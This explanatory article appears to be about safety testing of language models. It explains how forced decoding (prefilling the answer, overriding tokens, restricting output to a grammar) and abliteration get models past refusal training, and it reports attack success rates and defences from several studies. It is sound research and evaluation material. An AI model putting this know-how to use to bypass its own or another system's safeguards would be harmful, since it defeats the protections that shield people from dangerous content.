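# Forced decoding and prompt-based elicitation in language model safety testing

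## What is the difference between forcing a model's tokens and asking it to comply?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that build chat assistants on these models train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or malicious software, and safety testers check how reliably they refuse. Most published tests use prompt-based elicitation, in which the tester rewords the request, wraps it in a story or adds instructions, and the model writes the whole answer itself. Other tests use forced decoding, in which the tester intervenes in the answer by writing its first words, ruling some words out or making others more likely, and the model supplies the rest. Both kinds of test produce a percentage of harmful answers, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because of how a model produces text.

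### One token at a time

A model builds its answer out of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 of them. At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

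$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service system with four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, so at a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the system would look up the order. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in fifty would deny the request. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the chance of a denial from 0.019 to 0.079, even though the model and the logits stay the same.

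The picking procedure, or decoder, is therefore separate from the model. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines a decoding scheme as the rule that maps logits to the next-token distribution. Anyone who controls that rule can change the output without changing the model's parameters.

After each pick the decoder appends the token to the text and the model computes a fresh set of logits. For a request $x$ and an answer whose earlier tokens are $y_{<t}$, the model supplies

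$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the probability of the next token given the request and the answer so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these terms, one per token. Nothing in the expression records where the earlier tokens came from. The model computes the same probabilities for the tenth token whether it generated the first nine itself or a tester typed them in.

### The user's turn and the model's turn

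A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that the software joins the messages and inserts control tokens to mark whose turn is whose. Before the model starts, the software usually adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

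In an ordinary chat product, the user controls only the text in the user's turn. The company writes the surrounding instructions (the system prompt), and the model writes everything after the marker that opens its own turn. But the model's turn is reserved for the model only by software convention, and developers write part of it themselves for harmless reasons. The same Hugging Face page shows how to start the assistant's message and have the model continue it. In its example, the user asks for an answer in JSON, a format for structured data. The developer supplies the opening bracket and the first field's name, and the model fills in the rest. Hugging Face recommends the technique for getting models to follow instructions more accurately.

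### How training makes refusal likely

Krishnamurthy describes two stages in which models acquire their habits. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model will continue a harmful request in whatever way similar text tends to continue. Alignment training then adjusts the model to be helpful, honest and safe. One common method trains it to imitate example answers. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers and shifts probability from the worse towards the better. In safety training, the better answer is usually a refusal in plain language and the worse one is the harmful completion, according to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026).

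After enough of this, a model's response to a harmful request is very likely to start with the first tokens of a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

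Training of this kind has much less opportunity to shape how a model continues after a different opening. Qi and colleagues give two reasons. First, people who write example answers hardly ever write one that starts to help with something harmful and then stops. Second, when training scores the model's own answers, a model that already opens with a refusal almost every time produces almost no harmful openings to penalise.

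How far into an answer a model still tends to refuse depends on how it was trained, and training methods have changed since 2024. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version and measures how strongly each one suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, well past the opening, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, on the paper's scale. So we can't assume that a finding about what one model does after a compliant opening applies to another model.

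### What the tester controls

The two methods differ in which part of $P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ the tester takes hold of.

In prompt-based elicitation the tester replaces the request $x$ with another text $x'$, and the model chooses every token of its answer. In forced decoding the tester can leave $x$ exactly as it was and takes over some of the choices in $y$, by fixing tokens, restricting them or reweighting them. The simplest variety is prefilling, in which the tester writes the first tokens of the answer and the model continues. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write it as

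$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}),$$

where $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ is the opening that the tester has fixed, $k$ tokens long. The model's first free choice is token $k+1$. Another variety is grammar-constrained decoding, which gives probability zero to every token that would break a given formal grammar.

The same words can be a prompt or a prefill, depending on where the tester puts them. Suppose a tester wants the answer to begin with a cheerful acceptance. Asking for one in the user's turn is a prompt, which may make the acceptance more likely, but the model can still open with a refusal. If the tester instead writes the acceptance at the start of the assistant's turn, it is a prefill, and the opening is fixed before the model generates anything.

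*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to the harmful prompt from changes to the system's configuration, and counts the system prompt as configuration, along with temperature and the decoding scheme. By the definitions used here, however, a test that changes only the system prompt is prompt-based elicitation, because the system prompt is text that the model reads and it fixes no token of the answer.

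Many assistants search a collection of documents and add what they find to the model's context, alongside the user's request. In a third case, retrieval control, the tester chooses or alters those documents but does not change the user's wording or force the tokens of the answer.

Forced decoding requires some control over generation, and the surest way to get it is to run the model oneself. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and control how it generates text. The company behind a closed-weight model runs it on its own machines and decides what customers may adjust. Some companies have allowed considerable control. For example, Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic let users steer its Claude models through prefilling.

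Researchers showed in 2023 that both prompting a model and forcing its tokens could defeat refusal. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automatic search to find strings of text that they appended to the request. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Make Them Spill the Beans!*, used no special prompt and forced models to output tokens that ranked low in their logits. Struppek and colleagues credit Vega and colleagues, also in 2023, with first showing that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models.

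### A toy example

Suppose a hypothetical model receives a harmful request. Its answer opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with compliance 1% of the time. An answer that opens with a refusal never turns harmful. After a compliant opening, the model completes the harmful answer 60% of the time and otherwise switches to a refusal.

When asked 10,000 times, this model refuses from the start about 9,900 times. In the other 100 answers it begins to comply, but it backs out of 40, leaving 60 harmful answers, or 0.6% of the total. When a compliant opening is fixed for another 10,000 runs, about 6,000 answers end up harmful, or 60%.

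The parameters are the same in both runs, and so is the request. What differs is the probability under measurement. Write $C$ for a compliant opening and $H$ for a harmful answer:

$$P(C \text{ and } H) = P(C) \times P(H \mid C) = 0.01 \times 0.6 = 0.006.$$

Asking estimates the left-hand side, the joint probability that the model starts to comply and carries the answer through. Forcing estimates $P(H \mid C)$, the conditional probability that the model carries the answer through once it has started that way. The hundredfold gap between the figures is 1 divided by 0.01 and comes entirely from the tester starting the answer for the model, so it would be wrong to say that forcing made the model a hundred times more dangerous or that asking missed 99% of the danger.

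Neither figure can stand in for the other, as two more imaginary models make plain.

| Model | Chance of a compliant opening | Chance of harm after it | Harmful when asked once | Harmful when the opening is forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example above) | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.6% | 60% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.6% | 1% |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.006% | 60% |

Asking a model to comply does not distinguish A from B, although B nearly always backs out of a bad start and A usually does not. Forcing the model's tokens reveals that difference, but it does not distinguish A from C, even though a user who simply asks will get a harmful answer from A a hundred times as often as from C.

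Rewording the request changes both the chance that the model begins with a compliant opening and the chance that harmful content follows it. If a new wording raised both chances to 0.9 for model A, asking would succeed 81% of the time. The 60% success rate from forcing is therefore an upper limit only for asking with the original request, and a different prompt could exceed it.

Real measurements have the same general shape as the toy. When Qi and colleagues forced aligned models to start with longer and longer openings from harmful answers, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50%. One difference is that their openings came from another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards broken, whereas the toy treats all compliant openings as alike. A forced test measures what follows the opening the tester chose, and a different opening can give a different figure.

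### Success rates, judges and threat models

Percentages like these are called the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge, which decides whether an answer counts as harmful, can be a person, a model or a rule as crude as a search for certain phrases. Struppek and colleagues used two language models built for the purpose. They counted an answer as a success only if both judges gave it at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much it would help with the harmful request. They did not show the judges the prefill, to avoid biasing the verdict.

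A judge is always a proxy for what one wants to know. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a judge from an ideal criterion, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a policy. They point out that a definition needs more than precision. For example, defining a harmful answer as one that "contains the word *hibiscus*" would be perfectly exact but useless.

A success rate also needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, what access they have and how many attempts they can make. The number of attempts matters a great deal when each one has a small chance of success. Someone who sends toy model A the request 100 times, with a fresh random draw each time, has about a 45% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Struppek and colleagues allowed for this by asking each question 115 times without a prefill, to match the number of prefills they tried. One version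 of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests when they were repeated without a prefill.

Which of the toy example's two numbers offers protection depends on the attacker's access to the model. A customer of a hosted service that offers no control over decoding can only write prompts, and must get past the 0.01 by rewording the request or trying repeatedly. Such attacks, known as jailbreaks, can still succeed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, found in August 2026 that several frontier models fell short of its minimal standard for safeguards against readily accessible jailbreaks. The hosting company can at least add filters that check inputs and outputs. Someone who has downloaded model A can switch such filters off and write the opening themselves, so the only remaining protection is the 40%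 chance that the model backs out.

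## What happens when the tester writes the start of the answer?

In prefilling, the tester leaves the request $x$ as it was and fixes the first $k$ tokens of the answer, so the model's first free draw is $y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$. To see what the tester has removed, write out how likely the model would be to produce the same answer unaided. For an answer of $n$ tokens, that probability splits into two products:

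$$\prod_{t=1}^{k} P(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \;\times\; \prod_{t=k+1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}, y_{k+1:t-1})$$

The first product covers the tester's opening and the second covers the rest. Prefilling sets the first to 1 and leaves the second alone.

Suppose a bookshop's assistant is a language model trained not to give away the endings of detective novels, and a customer asks who did it. A revealing answer would open with five particular tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.001, because it nearly always opens with a refusal, and gives each of the next four 0.9, because the rest of the phrase follows naturally. On its own, the model produces this opening with probability 0.001 × 0.9⁴, or about once in 1,500 runs. A tester who types the five tokens as the start of the answer makes the opening certain, but whether the model then names the murderer depends on the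 tokens from the sixth onwards. If training lowered only the probability of the first token, it doesn't make the model any less likely to name the murderer after that opening.

The model can still stop and refuse at any point after the opening. But in the text it learned from, a sentence that starts to explain something usually continues, and safety training has traditionally included few examples of stopping midway.

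Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, traced the effect of a prefill inside small open-weight models. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words from its output vocabulary. With it they followed a refusal signal, based on words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness signal, based on words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", through the prefill and into the answer. Both signals weakened during the prefill. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level that harmless requests produce, while the harmfulness signal stayed above that level. Once the model was generating freely, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones. Artificially raising the refusal signal made attacks succeed much less often, and the paper builds a defence on this. A prefilled model therefore still seems to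 carry the information that a request is harmful, but that information no longer leads to a refusal.

### Early results, 2023 and 2024

In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) tested prefilling on two families of open-weight chat models, Llama-2 and Vicuna. They had a second model write the start of an answer to each of 485 harmful requests, which took about a second per request. They noted that attacks that search for an adversarial prompt could take one or two hours per request.

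Without a prefill, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave almost no harmful answers. With one, an author who read the answers judged 91% harmful, while Llama Guard, a model built to classify such text, flagged 66%. Vega and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied too heavily on phrases like "I'm sorry" and missed harmful answers that also contained an apology. They also found it much easier to get a harmful answer than a high-quality one. Some of the answers they counted as successes contained only very general information, and possibly errors.

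Six months later Qi and colleagues offered an explanation, which they called shallow safety alignment. On their account, safety training had changed the models mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. To measure this, they compared each chat model with the base model it came from. They fed both models the same harmful answers and computed, at each position $k$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities:

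$$D_k = \sum_i P_{\text{chat}}(i \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(i \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(i \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

This number is zero when the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Further into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the model without safety training did.

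In another experiment, Qi and colleagues reversed the prefilling by starting the base models' answers with the opening words of a refusal. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests without a prefill, but only to between 2.1% and 16.4% with one, depending on the wording. Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A few typed words could therefore produce much of the effect of safety training, which suggests that the training had needed to change little beyond the opening words of an answer.

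To fix this, they proposed training on the missing examples. Each of the 256 new examples contained a harmful request followed by a refusal. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers. They then measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output after prefills of different lengths.

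| Harmful tokens prefilled | ASR, original model | ASR, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

In the original model, most of the increase in harmful answers came from the first five prefilled tokens, and the next 35 added only 15 percentage points, as one would expect if the refusal behaviour sat at the very start of the answer. The extra training removed nearly all of the effect but slightly lowered the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also made attacks without a prefill less successful. For example, the success rate of Zou and colleagues' adversarial strings on one test set fell from 65.6% to 19.0%.

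The longest prefill in the table is 40 tokens, well within the 100 that the training covered, so the result doesn't show what happens beyond 100 tokens. Qi and colleagues also found that anyone able to fine-tune the improved model on harmful data could still break it.

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, and developers have since changed how they train models. The basic idea has held up in newer work, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used staged training that also made models more resistant to prefilling, and it attributes this to the training's deeper suppression of unsafe tokens.

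### Fifty open-weight models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI published what they describe as the largest study of prefilling so far. It covers 50 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, and several generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

The researchers wrote five prefills for each of 23 strategies and tried all 115 on each of 179 unambiguously harmful requests. For the baseline, they made 115 attempts at each request without a prefill. In both conditions, an answer counted only if both judge models approved it.

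The study reports success in two ways. The more generous measure, any-of-K success with K = 115, counts a request as successful if at least one of its 115 answers was harmful. The stricter measure uses only the five variants of the single strategy that worked best on a given model. The results for the large recent models were as follows.

| Model | No prefill, any of 115 | Best single strategy | Any of 115 prefills |
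|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 update) | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the reasoning | 0.6% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the final answer | 30% | 91% | 100% |

The right-hand column approaches 100% for nearly every model. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking look equally unsafe there, but their baselines differ widely. When testers only repeated the request, DeepSeek-R1 usually complied, whereas Kimi-K2-Thinking kept refusing more than nine requests in ten. A prefill therefore mainly saves time with DeepSeek-R1, while attacks on Kimi-K2-Thinking usually fail without one.

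The same holds for several older models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave at least one harmful answer to 93% of requests without a prefill and 98% with one. The difference is small because, with 115 attempts, the baseline was already close to 100%. On the stricter five-variant count, the figures are 67% and 93%.

The baseline also depends on which requests the testers choose. On a second set, the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, the same version of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to only 22% without a prefill. With prefills, the success rate was 90%.

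Even the best single strategy averaged only 74% across six large recent models, so the near-perfect figures depend on an attacker trying many openings and recognising a useful answer. This is easy for attackers who run the model on their own hardware, because no one else is tracking their attempts.

Larger models were no safer. Within most families, the any-of-115 figure was about the same at every size. The one clear exception was Alibaba's Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, where it rose with size, from 70% for the 4-billion-parameter version to 84% for the 235-billion one. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training matters more than parameter count.

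Much of Qwen3-Next Thinking's lead in robustness over other models prefilled in the ordinary way comes from the scoring rule. Prefilling succeeded on 96% of requests by one judge's verdict and 100% by the other's, but on 75% when both had to approve the same answer, because they often disagreed on this model. The judges differed even more on GPT-OSS-120B when the prefill went into its reasoning, with success rates of 40% by one judge, 84% by the other and 25% by both. Requiring agreement is a sensible guard against false alarms, but it also makes a model whose harmful answers are borderline or confusingly laid out score as more robust than one whose harmful answers are plain.

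### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

Most of the newest models in the study are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the final answer and separate the two with special markers. A tester can therefore write the start of either the reasoning or the final answer.

Struppek and colleagues usually put the prefill at the start of the reasoning. When attacks on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models succeeded, the harmful content was typically almost entirely in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its final answer.

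GPT-OSS-120B behaved differently with the same prefills in its reasoning. It mostly wrote a short note on why the request was not allowed and then declined, and its any-of-115 rate was 25%. When the testers left the reasoning empty and put the prefill in the final answer, the rate was at least 99% for both sizes of GPT-OSS. The two tests used the same weights and requests, and differed only in whether the model did its own reasoning between the tester's words and the answer.

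Skipping the reasoning stage can increase harmful answers even without a prefill. GPT-OSS-120B gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of requests in 115 attempts under normal conditions, and to 30% when the tester left the reasoning empty and forced no other words. The 30% figure is the "no prefill" baseline for the final-answer test, but it already involves some forced decoding because the tester forces the reasoning to be empty. Much of this model's refusal seems to depend on the reasoning stage. The Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next models, however, largely still reasoned despite the markers meant to skip that stage.

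Researchers disagree about whether an attack has succeeded when the model produces a harmful chain of reasoning and then refuses. Struppek and colleagues count it as a success. When they read through successful attacks, they found that the harmful content was usually well organised, often as numbered steps or working code, whereas reasoning on mathematics problems can be a jumble of false starts. Vega and colleagues took the same view in 2023, before reasoning models were common, and counted an answer as harmful even if the model backtracked at the end, since an attacker wants the content and doesn't care about the apology after it. They did not count answers in which the model began to comply but gave up before supplying anything useful.

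This seems right for an open-weight model, because the user's own computer generates every token and the user can read all of them, including those that came before a refusal.

The case for counting harmful reasoning as a successful attack is weaker for a hosted product that hides the reasoning and shows only the final answer. If the model refuses in that answer, the customer sees only the refusal, and the test overstates what the customer can get. A late refusal also shows that the model can recover after writing harmful steps, though too late to keep those steps from anyone who can read the reasoning. A single success rate combines these responses with ones where the model never refuses, so measuring recovery requires separate counts for the reasoning and the final answer.

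### Does the model still think clearly?

A harmful answer matters less if the attack also makes the model incompetent. Struppek and colleagues checked whether their strategies had this effect by applying them to harmless problems from MATH-500 (mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

Prefilling GPT-OSS-120B's final answer while leaving its reasoning empty gave an attack success rate of at least 99%, but it also made the model much less accurate on benchmarks. The model normally solves 96.2% of MATH-500. Almost every prefill strategy lowered that score by between 10 and 54 percentage points, and the three strategies that were most effective across models lowered it by 17, 38 and 34 points. On GPQA Diamond, where the model normally scores 70.3%, the average loss was 14.8 points.

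The two Qwen3-Next models kept their reasoning and lost little or nothing on MATH-500 under most strategies. A few prefills improved their scores slightly. The drops came mainly from strategies that garble the text, which rarely succeeded as attacks. Both models mostly kept their scores on GPQA Diamond, although some strategies lowered them.

The trade-off for GPT-OSS was avoidable. The researchers wrote a prefill specifically for that model, with little effort by their account. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the model's scores by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. It also produced longer harmful answers, averaging 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general strategies. A tailored prefill for Qwen3-Next Thinking raised success from 32% to 55%, and a further variant raised it to 84%. The two models' resistance to general-purpose prefills therefore did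 not hold against prefills tailored to them.

Abliteration, another threat to open-weight models, edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. People publish abliterated versions of popular models for anyone to download. Struppek and colleagues asked three of these the same 179 requests, five times each and without a prefill. The abliterated Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct to 92% and GPT-OSS-120B to 98%. These rates are roughly the same as those the full set of prefills achieved on the original versions.

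To compare quality, the researchers paired the most helpful harmful answer from each method and had GPT-5.2 judge the pairs for clarity, completeness and depth. For GPT-OSS-120B, it judged the prefilled answer better in 86.9% of cases. For the Qwen3-Next models, it judged the abliterated answer better in 85.8% of cases for Instruct and 92.2% for Thinking. Prefilling may have had an advantage because the attacker could pick the best of far more than five answers. This strengthens the Qwen results, since prefilled answers usually lost despite the wider choice.

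The success rates are roughly equal only when the tester has many prefills to try. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) used a single fixed prefill on models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, with harmful requests from the BeaverTails benchmark.

| Model family | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15% | 30% | 68% | 80% |
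| Qwen | 30% | 27% | 70% | 68% |
| Gemma | 6% | 20% | 93% | 96% |

One opening worked modestly on Llama and Gemma and not at all on Qwen, while abliteration worked on all three. FAR.AI's results on other Qwen models suggest that the choice of opening is a more likely explanation for the failure than a general resistance to prefilling. A tester who tried only this opening on the Qwen model might conclude too soon that prefilling doesn't work on it.

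Struppek and colleagues caution that their success rates may not carry over to specialised technical problems, because their requests mostly ask for general information and need little reasoning. Automated judges made every decision, and a manual check found a few errors in both directions, which the researchers believe did not affect the overall trends. The researchers did not verify that the harmful answers were correct, because that would take sensitive expertise. They expect most of them to be correct because the models are accurate on harmless questions. This is least certain for GPT-OSS with its reasoning skipped, since its accuracy on harmless questions dropped sharply. They left to later work how well prefilling works in combination with adversarial prompts and how the length of a prefill affects its success.

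### Models released later in 2026

The FAR.AI study ends with models available in January 2026. Researchers have since tested a few newer ones, on a much smaller scale.

Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) included DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters released in April, among the models they tested in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*. They sent it 100 harmful requests through DeepSeek's own service, once each per condition. Without a prefill, it complied with none. With a prefill in the answer, the success rate was 19% for one kind of opening and 56% for another. These rates are based on one attempt per request, so comparing them with FAR.AI's any-of-115 figures would not show that DeepSeek has become safer.

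They also gave the model a complete harmful chain of reasoning and let it write its own answer, but success stayed at about 0% on all three models they tested. When they prefilled the answer as well, success rose to as much as 99%, depending on the model.

The zero is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that prefills in the reasoning work on nearly everything, because the two studies count different text. Struppek and colleagues wrote only the start of the reasoning, let the model continue it, and counted harmful content wherever it appeared. Brůna and colleagues wrote the reasoning themselves and judged only what the model added. The model still chose the first token of its answer, where refusals usually start, and it refused. Both results fit the formula at the start of this section, that a prefill removes the model's choice over only the tokens it covers.

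Two features of the setup call for caution. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the judge and one of the models tested, although one of the researchers rescored 100 of its answers by hand and agreed exactly on 92. The other two models were closed, and a test through a hosted service can't separate what a model learned in training from the effects of other systems the company runs around it. The results for these two models differed widely. After an answer prefill, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave harmful answers to about 80% of requests and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1%, so high success rates are not an inevitable result of generating text one token at a time.

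*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested Qwen3.5-9B and two smaller models with special safeguards. Harmful answers increased substantially when testers combined a prefill with a malicious system prompt, but the result does not show how much the prefill contributed.

One of those smaller models had a safeguard against harmful fine-tuning. Such safeguards vary in how well they protect against prefilling. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, the fixed prefill raised a small Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 34% with a safeguard called SEAM, but only from 1% to 2% with another called TAR. Abliteration still raised the TAR version's rate to 26%, so a model that resists one prefill can be vulnerable to other forms of tampering.

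## What happens when the tester overrides, restricts or reweights token choice?

A prefill fixes tokens only at the start of an answer. A tester who controls the decoder can also intervene at any later step, by overriding the model's choice, restricting it or changing its odds. One formula covers all three. If $P(i)$ is the model's probability for token $i$, the tester gives each token a weight $w_i$ of zero or more, and the decoder draws from

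$$P'(i) = \frac{w_i\,P(i)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(j)}$$

Overriding gives one token a weight of 1 and every other token 0. Restricting gives every permitted token 1 and every forbidden token 0. Reweighting can use any weights, so it can make a token more or less likely without making it certain or impossible.

The customer-service system described earlier chooses whether to look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. The table shows its next-token probabilities when the tester forces a denial, when the tester permits only a question or a denial, and when the tester multiplies the weight of a denial by ten.

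| Next token | Unchanged | Overridden | Restricted | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.637 | 0 | 0 | 0.544 |
| Escalate | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 0.173 |
| Ask a question | 0.142 | 0 | 0.882 | 0.121 |
| Deny the request | 0.019 | 1 | 0.118 | 0.162 |

Overriding a token leaves the model no choice at that step, restricting leaves it some, and reweighting leaves it the most. Over a whole answer, however, overriding can leave the model more choice than restricting, because a tester may override only two or three tokens out of several hundred, whereas a restriction usually applies at every step.

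### Overriding a few tokens

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues built LINT, an early system for testing overrides. It let a model answer a harmful question, then found the sentence where the answer turned into a refusal. It discarded the text from there on, had the model write an alternative sentence starting with each of the 1,000 most likely first tokens, and kept the one that best addressed the question. The model then continued by itself until it refused again.

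LINT had to intervene 2.76 times per question on average. Most interventions came at the first token of the answer, where refusals usually begin. After each one, the models went on producing harmful content for about 74 to 90 tokens on average before they needed another. If $S$ is the set of positions that the tester overrides, the model's own contribution to the answer is

$$\prod_{t \notin S} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

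and prefilling is the special case in which $S$ is the first $k$ positions.

When Zhang and colleagues forced Llama-2-70B's output only at the start of its answer, they got harmful answers to 26 of 50 questions. When they could intervene again later, they got 47. In the additional 21 cases, the model apparently turned away from a harmful answer after a compliant opening, and the tester had to intervene again to get one.

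LINT's headline result is a 92% success rate, against 62% for prompt attacks. An answer counted as a success only if two classifiers flagged it as toxic and human reviewers then found it relevant, complete and clear. The 92% is LINT's average over five open-weight models in a single round. The 62% is the rate for one prompt attack, Zou and colleagues' adversarial strings, on Llama-2-70B alone. LINT still did better on that model, with a rate of 94%. The rate for a second prompt attack, GPTFuzzer, was only 50%.

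Extra attempts closed most of the gap between LINT and the two prompt attacks, GPTFuzzer and adversarial strings. When a question counted as a success if any of five rounds worked, LINT reached 100% on Llama-2-70B and both prompt attacks reached 92%. LINT was still faster, averaging 229 seconds per success, compared with 1,093 for GPTFuzzer and 2,111 for the adversarial strings.

The phrase "a single round" can also mislead, because LINT may have looked through 1,000 candidate sentences at each intervention to assemble its one answer. The result shows that a search guided by a classifier could find a harmful answer, but it provides little evidence of how often the model would give that answer unaided.

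The attack assumed that the tester could see the logits for each token, but not the model's weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this access, and in 2023 some commercial services provided part of it. When the researchers limited themselves to the five highest-ranked tokens at each step, success on Llama-2-70B fell to 8%. Three commercial OpenAI models for which only the top five were available gave harmful answers to between 46% and 76% of questions, so the same limit protected some models much less than others.

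A low success rate can also have causes unrelated to safety. LINT got one harmful answer out of 50 from Meta's Python version of Code Llama, because the model kept repeating itself. With a penalty on repetition, it got 30. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are best read as showing how models with early safety training responded to this kind of pressure.

### Restricting the answer to a grammar

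A formal grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings are valid, such as the syntax rules of Python. Developers use grammar-constrained decoding mainly to stop a model from producing code or data that other software can't read. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual method, in which a parser reads the partial answer and returns the tokens that may come next, and the decoder discards the others.

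Write $V_G(y_{<t})$ for the tokens that grammar $G$ allows after the text so far. The decoder masks the rest, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero, and then scales up the survivors so that they add up to 1:

$$P_G(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbb{1}[y_t \in V_G(y_{<t})]}{\sum_{v \in V_G(y_{<t})} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A token belongs to $V_G(y_{<t})$ if at least one valid answer begins with the text so far followed by that token.

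An English sentence such as "I can't help with that" is not a valid Python program. If the tester restricts output to a grammar that contains no refusals at all, the probability of a refusal is zero, however likely the model would be to refuse without the restriction.

Suppose that a model's answer to some harmful coding request is a refusal with probability 0.97, harmful code with probability 0.02 and harmless code with probability 0.01. Take away the refusals and keep the other two in proportion:

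$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{code}) = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.01} = \frac{2}{3}$$

When the tester rules out refusals, harmful code rises from 2% of the output to 67%. The model was already twice as likely to write harmful code as harmless code, and the restriction doesn't change that ratio. A second model could also refuse 97% of the time but write harmful code 0.1% of the time and harmless code 2.9% of the time. Under the same restriction, it would write harmful code about 3% of the time. A tester can't distinguish these two models by their refusal rates alone.

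### A standard Python grammar as an attack

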